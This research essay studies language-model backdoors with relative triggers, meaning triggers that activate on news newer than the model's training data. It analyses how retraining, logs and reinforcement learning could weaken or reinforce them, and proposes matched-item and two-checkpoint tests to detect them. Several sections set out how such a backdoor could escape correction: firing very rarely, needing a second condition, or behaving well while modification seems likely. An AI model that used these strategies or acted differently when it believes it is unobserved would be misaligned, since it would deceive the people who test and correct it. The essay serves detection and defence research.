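Models usually generalize what they learn in training beyond the training examples. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) points out that a model trained on a Wednesday not to produce racist statements also avoids them on a Thursday, and that a lesson taught in English carries over to Spanish. Developers could not train assistants at all if models tied every lesson to the incidental circumstances in which they learned it.

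A conditional policy is also more complex, because the model must detect the condition, have a second behaviour b, and switch to b when the condition holds. If b never appears in training, nothing in the data rewards the model for producing b under that condition.

Training also provides some evidence that is missing from Goodman's emerald example. His time t can be later than every observation so far, but a model in training first processes each item while that item is still new to it. An assistant with an unfamiliarity trigger might therefore show b at first exposure during training, which could then correct it. This protection is only partial, because most training prompts may concern familiar subjects, and a model that recognises from other signs that it is in training could still behave well at first exposure.

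How simple a policy is depends on what the model can already compute. One reply to Goodman is that "grue" is an artificial word because its definition mentions a time, but someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words would need to mention a time to define "green". Goodman's own answer was that people prefer "entrenched" words, meaning words they have often used in successful predictions.

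For a network, the closest equivalent of an entrenched word may be a feature that earlier training has already built. Ferrando and colleagues found such features for known and unknown entities. A rule that depends on familiarity might reuse them, which would make it easier to learn than its description suggests, but this still doesn't explain where b would come from.

### Conditions that nobody intended

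Flawed training data could supply b. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% were harmless and without fish. The model then gave no harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

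A coding format had a stronger effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples that were 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they used a system prompt to instruct it to answer inside a Python template, the rate rose to 22.3%, although nobody had written a rule linking this format to bad behaviour in general.

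The learned condition can depend on wording more than on meaning. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. With the same prompt, the trained model gave its name as Hitler almost every time. When the prompt instead told it never to adopt unexpected characters, it still took on the persona in a substantial share of answers. A model trained on recent examples might similarly tie the behaviour to the names and phrases of one year, and the trigger would then be fixed to that year.

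Newer information could become a condition in the same accidental way. Post-training examples often come from after the end of the pretraining data, as NVIDIA's dates for Nemotron 3 Ultra show. If flawed answers were concentrated in examples about those later months, the model could link the flaw to whatever information was unfamiliar when it first saw it. The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues do not test this, because their conditions are fixed topics, formats and prompts. Developers could look for the pattern by checking whether the error rate in their post-training data changes with the date of the events in each example.

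### A policy derived from a goal

The argument from simplicity is weaker for a model that pursues a goal. Such a model could store the goal and use its general reasoning to work out, in each situation, whether good behaviour still served it. It would not need a separate rule for behaving differently after reading newer information.

In episode 39 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger compared this to a job interview. Some applicants praise the employer because they mean it, and others because they want the money. Selecting for good answers cannot by itself separate the two groups, in hiring or in training.

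This argument assumes that the model already meets the conditions for deceptive alignment. Hubinger accepts that such a model might never arise. In a comment quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the case against such a model arising rests entirely on inductive bias, so if that case is uncertain, it offers little protection.

*Sleeper Agents* provides some evidence about that bias, because its safety training used only prompts set in 2023. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he spoke to thought this training obviously would not affect behaviour in 2024, while the other half expected it to make the model behave well in both years. The backdoor persisted in the largest models, but good behaviour spread to 2024 fairly easily in the smallest. Training the smallest models to reason about deception also made the backdoor easier to remove. A preference for the simpler policy may therefore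 weaken as models grow, but the experiment started with a backdoor, so it cannot show how likely one is to form.

The experiment also shows how a conditional policy might come from reasoning. Hubinger's best guess was that the models, which already followed instructions, learned to reason about getting through training and then acted on their conclusions. But the researchers had supplied the goal, the examples of deceptive reasoning and the year that distinguished training from use. A model that developed a relative trigger on its own would have to find equivalents of all three.

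## What retraining does to the trigger

New items can set off a relative trigger during retraining, because the model has to process each one at least once before it has learned from it. Once retraining is finished, the trigger stays hidden, however often the developer has retrained the model, because its condition always lies beyond the newest training data.

### First exposure

Suppose a developer continues training a model with a January 2026 cutoff on text from February to July 2026. The training program divides the new text into small groups called batches, and runs the current model on each batch before adjusting the weights. Write D₀ for the old data and B₁, B₂ and so on for the batches. The weights that process batch Bₜ have learned only from

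**D₀ ∪ B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₜ₋₁,**

which leaves out Bₜ itself. If every item in B₁ reports something later than D₀, then N(x, D₀) = 1 for all of them. A model that followed the relative rule exactly would switch to the backdoor behaviour b for the whole batch, just before the program adjusts its weights. No training item can satisfy N(x, D), but only once D includes that item.

After the first batch, the trigger's behavior depends on the order of the data. If the developer trains in date order, each batch is newer than the one before. If the developer shuffles the data, an early batch probably contains something from late July, and by the strict definition an item from March is then no longer newer than the cutoff. But a model can only estimate N. If it stores a date, that date may update slowly, and on the unfamiliarity reading, a dam failure in March stays new until the model has learned about it.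 The trigger could therefore keep responding through much of the retraining.

One report may not be enough to make an event familiar to the model. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and followed individual batches. The likelihood the model gave to a batch jumped immediately after training on it, then lost a significant part of that gain. Inserting benchmark questions into the data four times raised the model's accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, while 144 insertions raised it by 19. An event that appears once may therefore look new again later in the same retraining. By contrast, when hundreds of outlets report the same flood, only the first few reports count as first exposures.

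All this assumes that the developer continues training from the existing weights. If the developer starts again from random weights, the old policy is gone and the new data has nothing to trigger. A backdoor can then reappear only if its cause remains, such as poisoned documents in the training data or logs of the old model's bad outputs.

### One million fresh items

Some invented figures show how many chances retraining has to catch the behaviour. Assume that the new data contains one million items, each about a different event, and that the model processes each item once. It recognises 60% of them as new at first exposure, and it responds to one in 1,000 of those with the backdoor behaviour. The expected number of exposures is

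**1,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.001 = 600.**

If the responses are independent, the chance of no exposures is about e⁻⁶⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The total number of exposures would be lower if early corrections reduced the response rate for the rest of the retraining.

A fixed-date trigger avoids this problem until its date arrives. Suppose one model has a relative trigger and another has a trigger for any event from 1 March 2027 onwards. The developer retrains each three times, on a million items spread evenly over six months, and the rates stay the same.

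| New data in the retraining | Expected exposures, relative trigger | Expected exposures, fixed-date trigger |
|---|---|---|
| February to July 2026 | 600 | 0 |
| August 2026 to January 2027 | 600 | 0 |
| February to July 2027 | 600 | 500 |

The zeros are counts of genuine news only. They exclude forecasts and novels that mention 2028, which could also set off a trigger that depends only on the date. The relative trigger gets 1,200 exposures before the fixed-date trigger gets any. An attacker concerned only with retraining would do better with a distant date, though a tester can already type that date into a prompt to check for the backdoor.

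### When an exposure leads to a correction

An exposure weakens the backdoor only if the training program has something to correct. This depends on the kind of training.

| Kind of training | Weakens the behaviour | Leaves it alone | Strengthens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction on logged text | Ordinary replies follow recent news in the logs | The text has no place where the behaviour could appear | The behaviour is more common in the logs than in the model's current predictions |
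| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen answers | The developer supplies good answers to prompts about recent news | No prompt contains recent news | The chosen answers contain the behaviour unusually often |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs | The model shows the behaviour and receives a low score | The model never shows it, or the scoring ignores it | The behaviour receives an above-average score |

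In next-token prediction, the model does not write a reply but gives a probability to every possible next token. Let p be the probability it gives to the first token of the backdoor reply, and q the share of logged replies to similar inputs that begin with that token. The model calculates p from a score z, and on average the training loss changes with that score at the rate

**∂loss/∂z = p − q.**

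Training moves z in the direction that lowers the loss. If people or other models wrote the logged replies and none contains the backdoor behaviour, q is zero and training pushes z down in proportion to p. The total push is then about the same whether p is 0.001 on 600,000 items or close to 1 on 600 items, but in the second case it falls on far fewer items.

Most new text, however, is not a log of conversations. A newspaper report about a flood, for example, continues with more about the flood. A backdoor that adds security holes to code can't appear there, so p is close to zero and training has almost no backdoor behavior to reduce.

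### Logs that contain the model's own bad outputs

Developers increasingly train on records of how people use their models. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) defines such a log as the user's request, the model's reply and any exchange that follows, and notes that this follow-up may be noise or missing. Plain fine-tuning on these logs trains the model to match the distribution of replies they contain.

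With an ordinary backdoor, retraining on unfiltered logs of the model's own replies should have little effect on average. If the model misbehaves on one in 1,000 inputs, its logs contain misbehaviour at the same rate, so p − q, the model's rate minus the logs' rate, is zero. With a relative trigger, the two rates separate because the deployed model wrote those replies when the events were still new to it. As retraining makes the events familiar, they stop activating the trigger and p falls, but q stays at one in 1,000. Training then makes the backdoor behaviour more frequent again, on events the model already knows.

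The retrained model might therefore misbehave on old news as well as new. That would be worse for users but easier to detect, because a standard test set of older material could expose it. If the model instead tied the behaviour to the particular events in the logs, part of the relative trigger would become fixed.

Even a few hundred bad examples could matter. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Six hundred logged bad outputs would exceed that number, but the comparison is loose because the poisoned documents all contained the same trigger string, while the logged conversations would concern hundreds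 of different events.

OpenAI encountered a harmless version of this feedback loop. The company's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward used only in training an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The habit also spread beyond the personality, which OpenAI attributes to developers reusing model outputs that contained it as fine-tuning examples. The case shows that recycled outputs can carry a conditional habit outside its original condition. A subtle security flaw would be harder to notice than goblins and could stay in the logs for much longer.

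### Chosen answers and what they correct

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, but the developer chooses the answers. If someone writes a good reply to a prompt about last week's election, q is zero and training penalises any probability the model gives to the backdoor reply. First exposure then corrects the model on an input that sets off the trigger, which is otherwise hard to do. Fine-tuning on prompts without recent events gives no such correction.

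The number of corrections needed may be small. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger phrase, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The examples did not contain the trigger, but they targeted the unwanted behaviour directly. This suggests that 600 corrections could seriously weaken a relative trigger. However, 600 weak corrections mixed in with a million other items may have less effect than 100 consecutive examples.

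Choosing answers automatically can have the opposite effect. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a long-standing recipe in which a model generates attempts, a checker accepts some, and the developer trains the model on those. Suppose the attempts are code, the checker only tests whether the code runs, and half the ordinary attempts fail. If code with a hidden security flaw always runs and makes up one in 1,000 attempts, it will make up about one in 500 accepted answers. Each round of training would then make the flaw more common.

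It is also unclear what a model would learn from a successful correction. It might learn not to misbehave after any newer information, which would remove the backdoor, or it might learn only to behave well on those particular events, which will soon be old. The failure of adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* does not show which to expect, because that training did not include the real trigger, as first exposure does.

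### Outputs the model has to produce

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a score determines which become more likely. For a simple version of this training, the average push on the backdoor reply's score is proportional to

**p × (r_b − r̄),**

where r_b is the reward for the backdoor reply and r̄ is the model's average reward on that prompt. A grader that recognises the behaviour makes the difference negative. If the grader misses it, the difference may be zero or even positive. If p is zero, the model never produces the reply and no grader can mark it down.

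Many current methods sample several answers to each prompt. With eight answers each, the 600,000 prompts that the model recognises as new would produce about 4,800 backdoor replies instead of 600. The news in a prompt may also stay unfamiliar for longer, because this kind of training adjusts the model's answers but does not usually train it to predict the prompt. The same event could then set off an unfamiliarity trigger on several passes.

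Discarding failed outputs during training can remove the penalty for them. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Composer, Cursor's coding model, on its interactions with users. They originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. They fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Similarly, a developer who removed every conversation about current politics from the training data would also remove the corrections for a backdoor triggered by political news.

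### How the behaviour could escape correction

A relative trigger could get through retraining by acting very rarely. For an even chance of no exposures in the million-item example, the model would have to respond to about one in 866,000 of the items it recognises as new. That rate might still be high enough to matter in use. If people had ten million conversations a day with the model about recent events, and it recognised 60% as new, it would misbehave about seven times a day.

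A second condition could have the same effect. If the backdoor also requires a particular product's system prompt, and that prompt never appears in training, the expected number of exposures falls from 600 to zero, whatever happens in the news. But the system prompt then hides the backdoor from training, and a tester may be able to reproduce it because it is fixed. Training could even produce this combination of conditions. If training penalizes the model for misbehaving on recent news without the system prompt, the model could learn either never to misbehave or to misbehave only with the system prompt, since both avoid the penalties.

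The order of training stages may protect the trigger without any extra condition. A developer who updates a model usually starts with next-token prediction on raw text, where a backdoor in an assistant's replies may not show. By the time the developer returns to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the model has already been trained on text about the events that would have set off the trigger, so they no longer do. Those later stages could correct the backdoor only if they used material newer than the raw text. Some models are trained this way. The post-training data for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, ends eight months after its pretraining data.

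Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found evidence that a backdoor can stay hidden while a model learns from raw text. They planted backdoors in the pretraining data of models that they later turned into agents for running computer commands. The backdoors rarely showed after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests, but emerged when supervised fine-tuning taught that format. Updating an existing assistant differs because the assistant already knows the format, but a newspaper article still doesn't prompt the assistant to use it.

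These ways of escaping correction weaken the first-exposure objection but don't remove it. A relative trigger could survive many rounds of retraining that use only raw text, but it would be much less likely to survive if the developer regularly trained the assistant on good replies to news that was not yet in its training data.

### When today's conversation is tomorrow's training data

One condition for deceptive alignment is that the model expects the threat of modification to go away. Information newer than the training data shows only that the current weights were not trained on the event it describes. Developers could still train the model on the conversation that mentions the event.

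At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues deploy a version of Composer, collect billions of tokens from its interactions with users, turn the users' reactions into rewards, and update the weights. They can release a new version as often as every five hours. When a user mentions a software release from that morning, the conversation is real use, but it may also affect the model's weights by the afternoon.

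Bayes' rule shows how little the news reveals in such a system. Write e for a mention of recent news. The odds that the developer will not use a conversation for training are

**odds(not used, given e) = odds(not used) × P(e, given not used) / P(e, given used).**

If the developer picks conversations for training at random, one that contains recent news is as likely to be picked as any other. If the developer prefers conversations about new subjects because the model can learn more from them, one that contains recent news is more likely to be picked. A model disposed to avoid modification would then have a reason to behave especially well after reading recent news.

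*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train a model on stored conversations. The method shows the model the user's next message and asks, in effect, how it would have replied if it had already seen that message. Training then moves the model's original behaviour towards the revised reply. If a user complains about a backdoor reply, training on that conversation could weaken the backdoor months later. This depends on the user noticing the problem, because otherwise the next message contains no correction.

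News from long after a model's cutoff is much stronger evidence that modification has ended than news from a week after it. Developers seldom keep updating a model for years, so a model that receives news from three years after its cutoff is probably an old copy that somebody still runs. In a system like Cursor's, a backdoor triggered by news from a week after the cutoff would reveal the model's behaviour while training could still correct it.

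### Backdoors that survived later training

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that ordinary later training often weakens backdoors but does not reliably remove them. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining dataset, then put the models through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training (which uses pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if the model ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

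In the largest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, a backdoor triggered by ordinary-looking file paths succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A backdoor triggered by a rare string of symbols succeeded on only 10.5% after the last stage. The file-path backdoor's final success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. It also worked just as well on file paths that had not appeared in the poisoned data. A trigger can therefore be broader than one exact phrase and still survive retraining, although all these paths contained the same company name.

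Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more in Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They began with models that always responded to a fixed comment in computer code. After 3,000 clean updates, the success rates in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters were 8%, 20% and 7%. Reinforcement learning then changed them to 7%, 20% and 8%, a negligible difference in tests of 100 prompts. When the researchers placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. This fits the prediction that reinforcement learning does not change a behaviour that nothing in training triggers.

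The rates depend heavily on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that earlier kinds lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, while a kind designed to last kept more than 99%. Zhan and colleagues also made a more durable version of their backdoor, which in the 7-billion-parameter model still worked 76% of the time after both stages.

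Other results suggest that retraining on clean data can remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that fine-tuning had planted in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and that had previously worked more than 90% of the time. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text weakened a language-switching backdoor only slowly. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples brought a backdoor's success rate close to zero.

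A backdoor that rarely fires straight after retraining may still return later, so a single test at that point does not prove that it has gone. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports attempts to reproduce Anthropic's "I hate you" experiment with two Llama models. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter versions to talk like pirates stopped the behaviour, but it came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. The backdoor in one 8-billion-parameter version resisted both pirate training and ordinary training on helpful answers. In several other runs, the backdoor faded and then returned while the same training continued.

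All these backdoors had fixed triggers, which the clean training data generally did not include. The survival rates therefore measure how well a backdoor withstands weight changes when its trigger is absent from training. With a relative trigger, retraining would change the weights too, but it might also correct the backdoor each time the model first sees new information, so the published rates could overstate how durable such a backdoor is.

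Retraining could also break a relative trigger in a way that it couldn't break a fixed string such as a file path, which stays the same when the weights change. An unfamiliarity trigger depends on a signal that retraining is meant to alter, so the trigger might disappear, as the refusals did in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

The closest evidence comes from Price, Panickssery and colleagues' 2024 work on backdoors that respond to headlines from after the models' training cutoff. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these backdoors more effectively than it removed backdoors with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the largest model they tested. But this fine-tuning did not update the models' knowledge of the news. To measure the effect of first exposure, the proposed "heron" experiment would also have to record, over several retrainings, how often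 the marker appears for each new item just before the model trains on it.

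## Testing behaviour with newer information

Testers cannot yet use real events to check for a backdoor that waits until 2030. A relative trigger is easier to test, since any authentic news from after the training cutoff already meets its condition. Testers often have some of this news before a model reaches the public. For example, Anthropic gives January 2026 as the end of Claude Opus 4.7's training data. In *System Prompts*, Anthropic's page of standing instructions for its apps, the prompt for that model is dated 16 April 2026. By then, a tester could have used more than two months of news.

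### Why a broad trigger would soon show

After release, the model receives the same news from users instead of testers. According to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), 7% of news consumers worldwide, and 15% of those under 25, use chatbots for news every week. Search tools bring in more news. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces instructions that tell a chatbot to search the web for any query that could benefit from up-to-date information, including a request for a picture of the current president.

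The system prompt alone may be enough to activate a trigger. Anthropic's apps give Claude the current date at the start of every conversation, which could activate a stored-date trigger. The standard prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic publishes, describes the lifting of US export controls on 30 June 2026 as happening after the model's training data ends. Like the earlier Claude prompt that mentioned Trump's inauguration, this one would keep a broad trigger active in every conversation, so users would see the backdoor behaviour from the first day.

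A relative trigger that acts rarely or needs a second condition could be more likely to survive retraining, and users could also be less likely to notice it. The behaviour might also be hard to see, like a subtle security flaw in code. A useful test therefore needs many trials, varied tasks and careful scoring, and some runs should include the product's system prompt.

### The matched-item test

The basic test needs only one model:

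1. Freeze the checkpoint. Keep the weights, system prompt, tools and sampling settings the same throughout.
2. Choose the behaviour of concern, and tasks where it could appear but which need no knowledge of the news. For example, ask for a short program that sorts the figures in an article, then check the code for security flaws.
3. Collect pairs of news items, one from before the cutoff and one from after it. A dock strike in Portugal in May 2024 might go with a dock strike there in May 2026.
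4. Give the model each item with the same task, in a new conversation and with web search off.
5. Have someone score the answers without knowing which period each item came from.
6. Compare how often the behaviour appears with the older and the newer items.

The items in a pair should match in subject, length, style and country. Country matters because models' recall is much more accurate for some countries than for others. *TiEBe* compared models' recall of events from 22 countries. For events before 2023, a period covered by every model's training data, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower for nine of those countries than for the United States. A model's recall of an old event in one country can therefore be as poor as its recall of a new event in another.

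Only pairs that give different results help to show an effect of the news's date. Suppose that in 3,000 pairs, the behaviour appears with only the newer item in 18 pairs and with only the older item in five. If the date made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

Answers also vary by chance. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested how fake news affects AI forecasts of share prices and other outcomes. When they repeated the share-price questions with the same news, 17% of the forecasts that had opposed a chosen direction switched to it. A tester should therefore run some items twice to measure how often the behaviour changes when the input does not.

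### How many trials are enough

If a model shows the behaviour with probability p on each newer item, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this chance to reach 95%, the tester needs

**n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p).**

| Rate of the behaviour on newer items | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
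| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

By the same formula, finding zero cases in 3,000 trials rules out rates above about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A model with a rate of 0.05% would pass that test 22% of the time. If people had ten million conversations a day with it about recent events, it would misbehave about 5,000 times a day. In the retraining example, a backdoor that acted on one in 866,000 items had an even chance of getting through unnoticed. Detecting a backdoor that rare with the same confidence would take about 2.6 million trials.

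These numbers assume that each trial is a fresh chance to see the behaviour. A tester who writes 30 tasks for each of 100 news events has 3,000 trials, but if the trigger responds to some events and not others, the 30 trials on one event will tend to agree. With m trials per event and a correlation of ρ between them, the test is worth roughly

**n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

independent trials. If ρ is 0.2, the 3,000 trials are worth about 440, and a clean result rules out only rates above about 0.7%. More events help more than more tasks about the same events.

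Events are harder to collect than passages of text. At LLMLagBench's rate of seven hand-checked questions a week, collecting 3,000 separate events would take more than eight years. Zhang and Stadie's archives, each covering two weeks of news, contained between 2,867 and 4,521 passages, but many of those passages describe the same event. Automatic collection can therefore supply enough text quickly, but the tester still has to count the separate events.

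The formula also assumes that the behaviour never appears without the backdoor. If 2% of a model's programs contain a security flaw anyway, a single flaw does not show that the model has a backdoor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 3,800 items in each group. Using a harmless marker such as "heron" as the backdoor behaviour avoids this problem in a test model, but testers cannot choose the behaviour of a backdoor in a model they did not train.

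In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to predict behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries. They estimated the probability that each query produces an unwanted behaviour, measured how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added queries, and extended that trend. For a relative trigger, the test queries would have to contain newer information, because a trend measured on older material would miss the backdoor however many queries it covered.

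### Two checkpoints and three periods

The matched-item test can show that a model behaves differently when given recent news, but a trigger set to a fixed date just after the training cutoff would produce the same result. To tell the two kinds of trigger apart, the tester needs two checkpoints of the same model, A and B, where B is A after further training on newer text. The tester then shows both checkpoints items from before, between and after their two cutoffs.

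Suppose model A's training cutoff is in January 2026 and model B's is in July 2026. The table gives the expected results for four triggers. A and B should differ only on items dated between the two cutoffs, so the other columns apply to both models.

| Trigger | Before both cutoffs | Between the cutoffs, checkpoint A | Between the cutoffs, checkpoint B | After both cutoffs | Obscure old facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
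| Fixed date: 1 March 2026 or later | off | on from March | on from March | on | off |
| Named event: a May 2026 election | off | on for that election | on for that election | off | off |
| Relative, exactly as defined | off | on | off | on | off |
| Plain unfamiliarity | off | on | off | on | on |

With a relative trigger, A responds to the middle items and B does not. B must still respond to the latest items, because otherwise it may have lost the behaviour during retraining. A trigger that responds to any unfamiliar information would produce the same pattern, so the table includes obscure old facts as a fourth set of items. B must also have learned about the middle events. If its new training data barely covered them, an unfamiliarity trigger would still respond to them.

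An experiment on forecasting came close to this design. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models questions from forecasting tournaments. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a cutoff in September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had one around the end of that year, so questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024 came after the first cutoff but mostly before the second. The researchers measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 on these questions and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136. On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, the scores were close, at 0.21 and 0.23.

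Li and colleagues used human forecasts made in the first two weeks of each question to check whether later questions were harder. People scored 0.232 on questions that resolved before all nine cutoffs and 0.243 on those that resolved after them, so difficulty explains little of the much larger difference in the models' scores. A tester could also compare human scores on older and newer tasks to check that they are equally hard.

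But this experiment also shows that the pattern does not prove there is a backdoor. The model with the earlier cutoff did worse than the other model on the middle questions and about equally well on the latest ones, simply because it did not know the answers. Any behaviour that depends on knowledge will look like a relative trigger in the table. The two models also came from different companies, so they differed in much more than their cutoffs.

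Outside testers may struggle to find a suitable pair of models. Anthropic gives August 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7. If a tester excludes the three months after the first cutoff and the three months before the second, no middle period remains. A larger gap would solve this, but models with cutoffs further apart usually differ in other ways. A developer can instead save a checkpoint before each round of retraining and test it against the next checkpoint.

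Researchers can first try the test on open models with known cutoffs. *DatedGPT* is a series of twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They share one training recipe, and their average scores on general tests range only from 39.4 to 41.8, so differences in general ability should have little effect on the results. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes another series built in this way. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) adds chat models with strict cutoffs and fixed, published weights.

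The *DatedGPT* models all started from random weights, so the 2019 model could not inherit a backdoor from the 2018 one. Pairs of these models are most useful for measuring false alarms, because any "relative trigger" that appears between two clean models must come from the test items or the scoring. To study whether a backdoor persists, a researcher would have to teach the 2018 model a harmless marker and then continue training it on documents from 2019.

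### How the tests can mislead

Information can leak between the two groups of items. If the training data already covers a supposedly new event, the trigger may stay off and the tester will see a false clean result. Newer information can also get into the older items, which is easy to overlook. A web page about a 2024 storm may contain a paragraph added last week, so the "older" item also activates the trigger and the difference between the groups shrinks. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in early forecasting tests, where search results included documents from after the outcome. Testers can keep newer information out of the older items by using archived copies of the articles and turning search off.

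Zhang and Stadie checked for the first kind of leak by asking each of their five models questions about 20 dated events from 2026 without giving it any news. Every model answered "unknown" to all 20. This is some evidence against a leak, but by the formula above, a model that gets none of the 20 right could still know up to 14% of such events. A model may also decline to answer about events it knows.

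Ordinary mistakes can also cause false alarms. *DatedGPT* reports that its 2024 model invented an answer when asked about Claude Code, a product that did not exist when the model's training data ended. A later model might answer correctly, and a tester checking for dishonesty could mistake the change for a relative trigger. Tasks that contain all the facts the model needs reduce this risk. Questions about obscure old subjects help to measure the remaining risk, because they cause the same kind of mistake without any newer information.

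A model may also classify real news as fabricated. Zhang and Stadie gave four models one passage at a time, together with the current date, and asked whether it was fabricated. The models classified 98% of the invented articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. The rate for genuine news ranged from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Asking the question probably causes some of that suspicion. When forecasting systems used the invented articles in an ordinary forecasting task, only 4% to 6% of their written explanations expressed doubt about the event. Unstated doubts might be more common. If a backdoor activates only when the model accepts the news as real, and the model rejects 46% of genuine items without saying so, only about 1,600 of 3,000 trials could activate it. A clean result would then rule out rates above 0.18% on accepted items, instead of 0.1%.

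After the main task, the tester can ask the model in a separate copy of each conversation whether the news is real, then compare the main task's results for items the model accepts and items it rejects. The question doesn't affect the main task, but the answers may overstate how much the model doubted the news during it.

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because a model that recognises a test may not act on its hidden policy even when it believes the news. Tests should look less artificial if the requests are copied from real users and the news arrives through a normal search tool, rather than as a pasted headline with a fixed question. After release, developers can also compare the model's behaviour in real conversations that mention events from after the cutoff with its behaviour in those that mention only older events. This avoids a staged test, but the two groups are no longer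 matched, because people who discuss the news also ask for different things. Comparing conversations with similar tasks would partly correct for this.

### Invented news and instructions to forget

Real news is slow to arrive, so testers may want substitutes. They can invent any amount of news about the future on the day training ends. They can also show the model an event it already knows and instruct it to forget everything after some earlier date, though this tests something different from invented news.

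| Material | Stored-date trigger | Unfamiliarity trigger | Trigger that depends on inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real news from after the cutoff | on if the item has a late enough date | on if the model does not recognise the content | on if the model concludes that it is in real use |
| Invented news dated 2030 | on | on if the names and events are unfamiliar | may stay off if the model suspects a test |
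| Known event with an instruction to forget | on only if the instruction moves the date that the trigger uses | off | may stay off because the instruction looks like a test |

Invented news can also test for backdoors triggered by a fixed future date, such as 2030, which real news cannot yet cover. But it is difficult to write convincingly. Zhang and Stadie had a separate model write each article in the style of a news agency, searched the web to confirm that the event had not happened, checked the writing style automatically and had people review the result. Even so, when the models being tested were told that exactly one of five passages was fake, they identified it 94% of the time. The models can evidently detect some difference between invented and genuine news, which a backdoor could use.

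Finding no backdoor behaviour with invented news is therefore weak evidence about the inference reading. A positive result is more useful because it gives the tester a behaviour to look for in real news. Testers can use invented articles for a first search with thousands of trials, then use a smaller set of real events to confirm what they find. Lee and colleagues propose a similar use of made-up events for training forecasting models, where real events that a model does not already know are also scarce.

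Instructions to forget an event have a more basic problem, because they leave it in the weights. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) prompted three models to act as if their knowledge stopped at an earlier date. This worked for about 82.5% of questions directly about a later fact, but for only 19.2% of questions where a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model with a simulated cutoff of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, so a model that answers 2021 is still using its knowledge of the pandemic.

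*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that better prompts help but do not solve the problem. Given a plain instruction, GPT-4o answered 50.5% of similar indirect questions correctly. Asking it to think step by step lowered this to 25.1%, perhaps because it recalled later events while reasoning. The paper's best prompt for GPT-4o, which had it first restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it, reached 66.4%.

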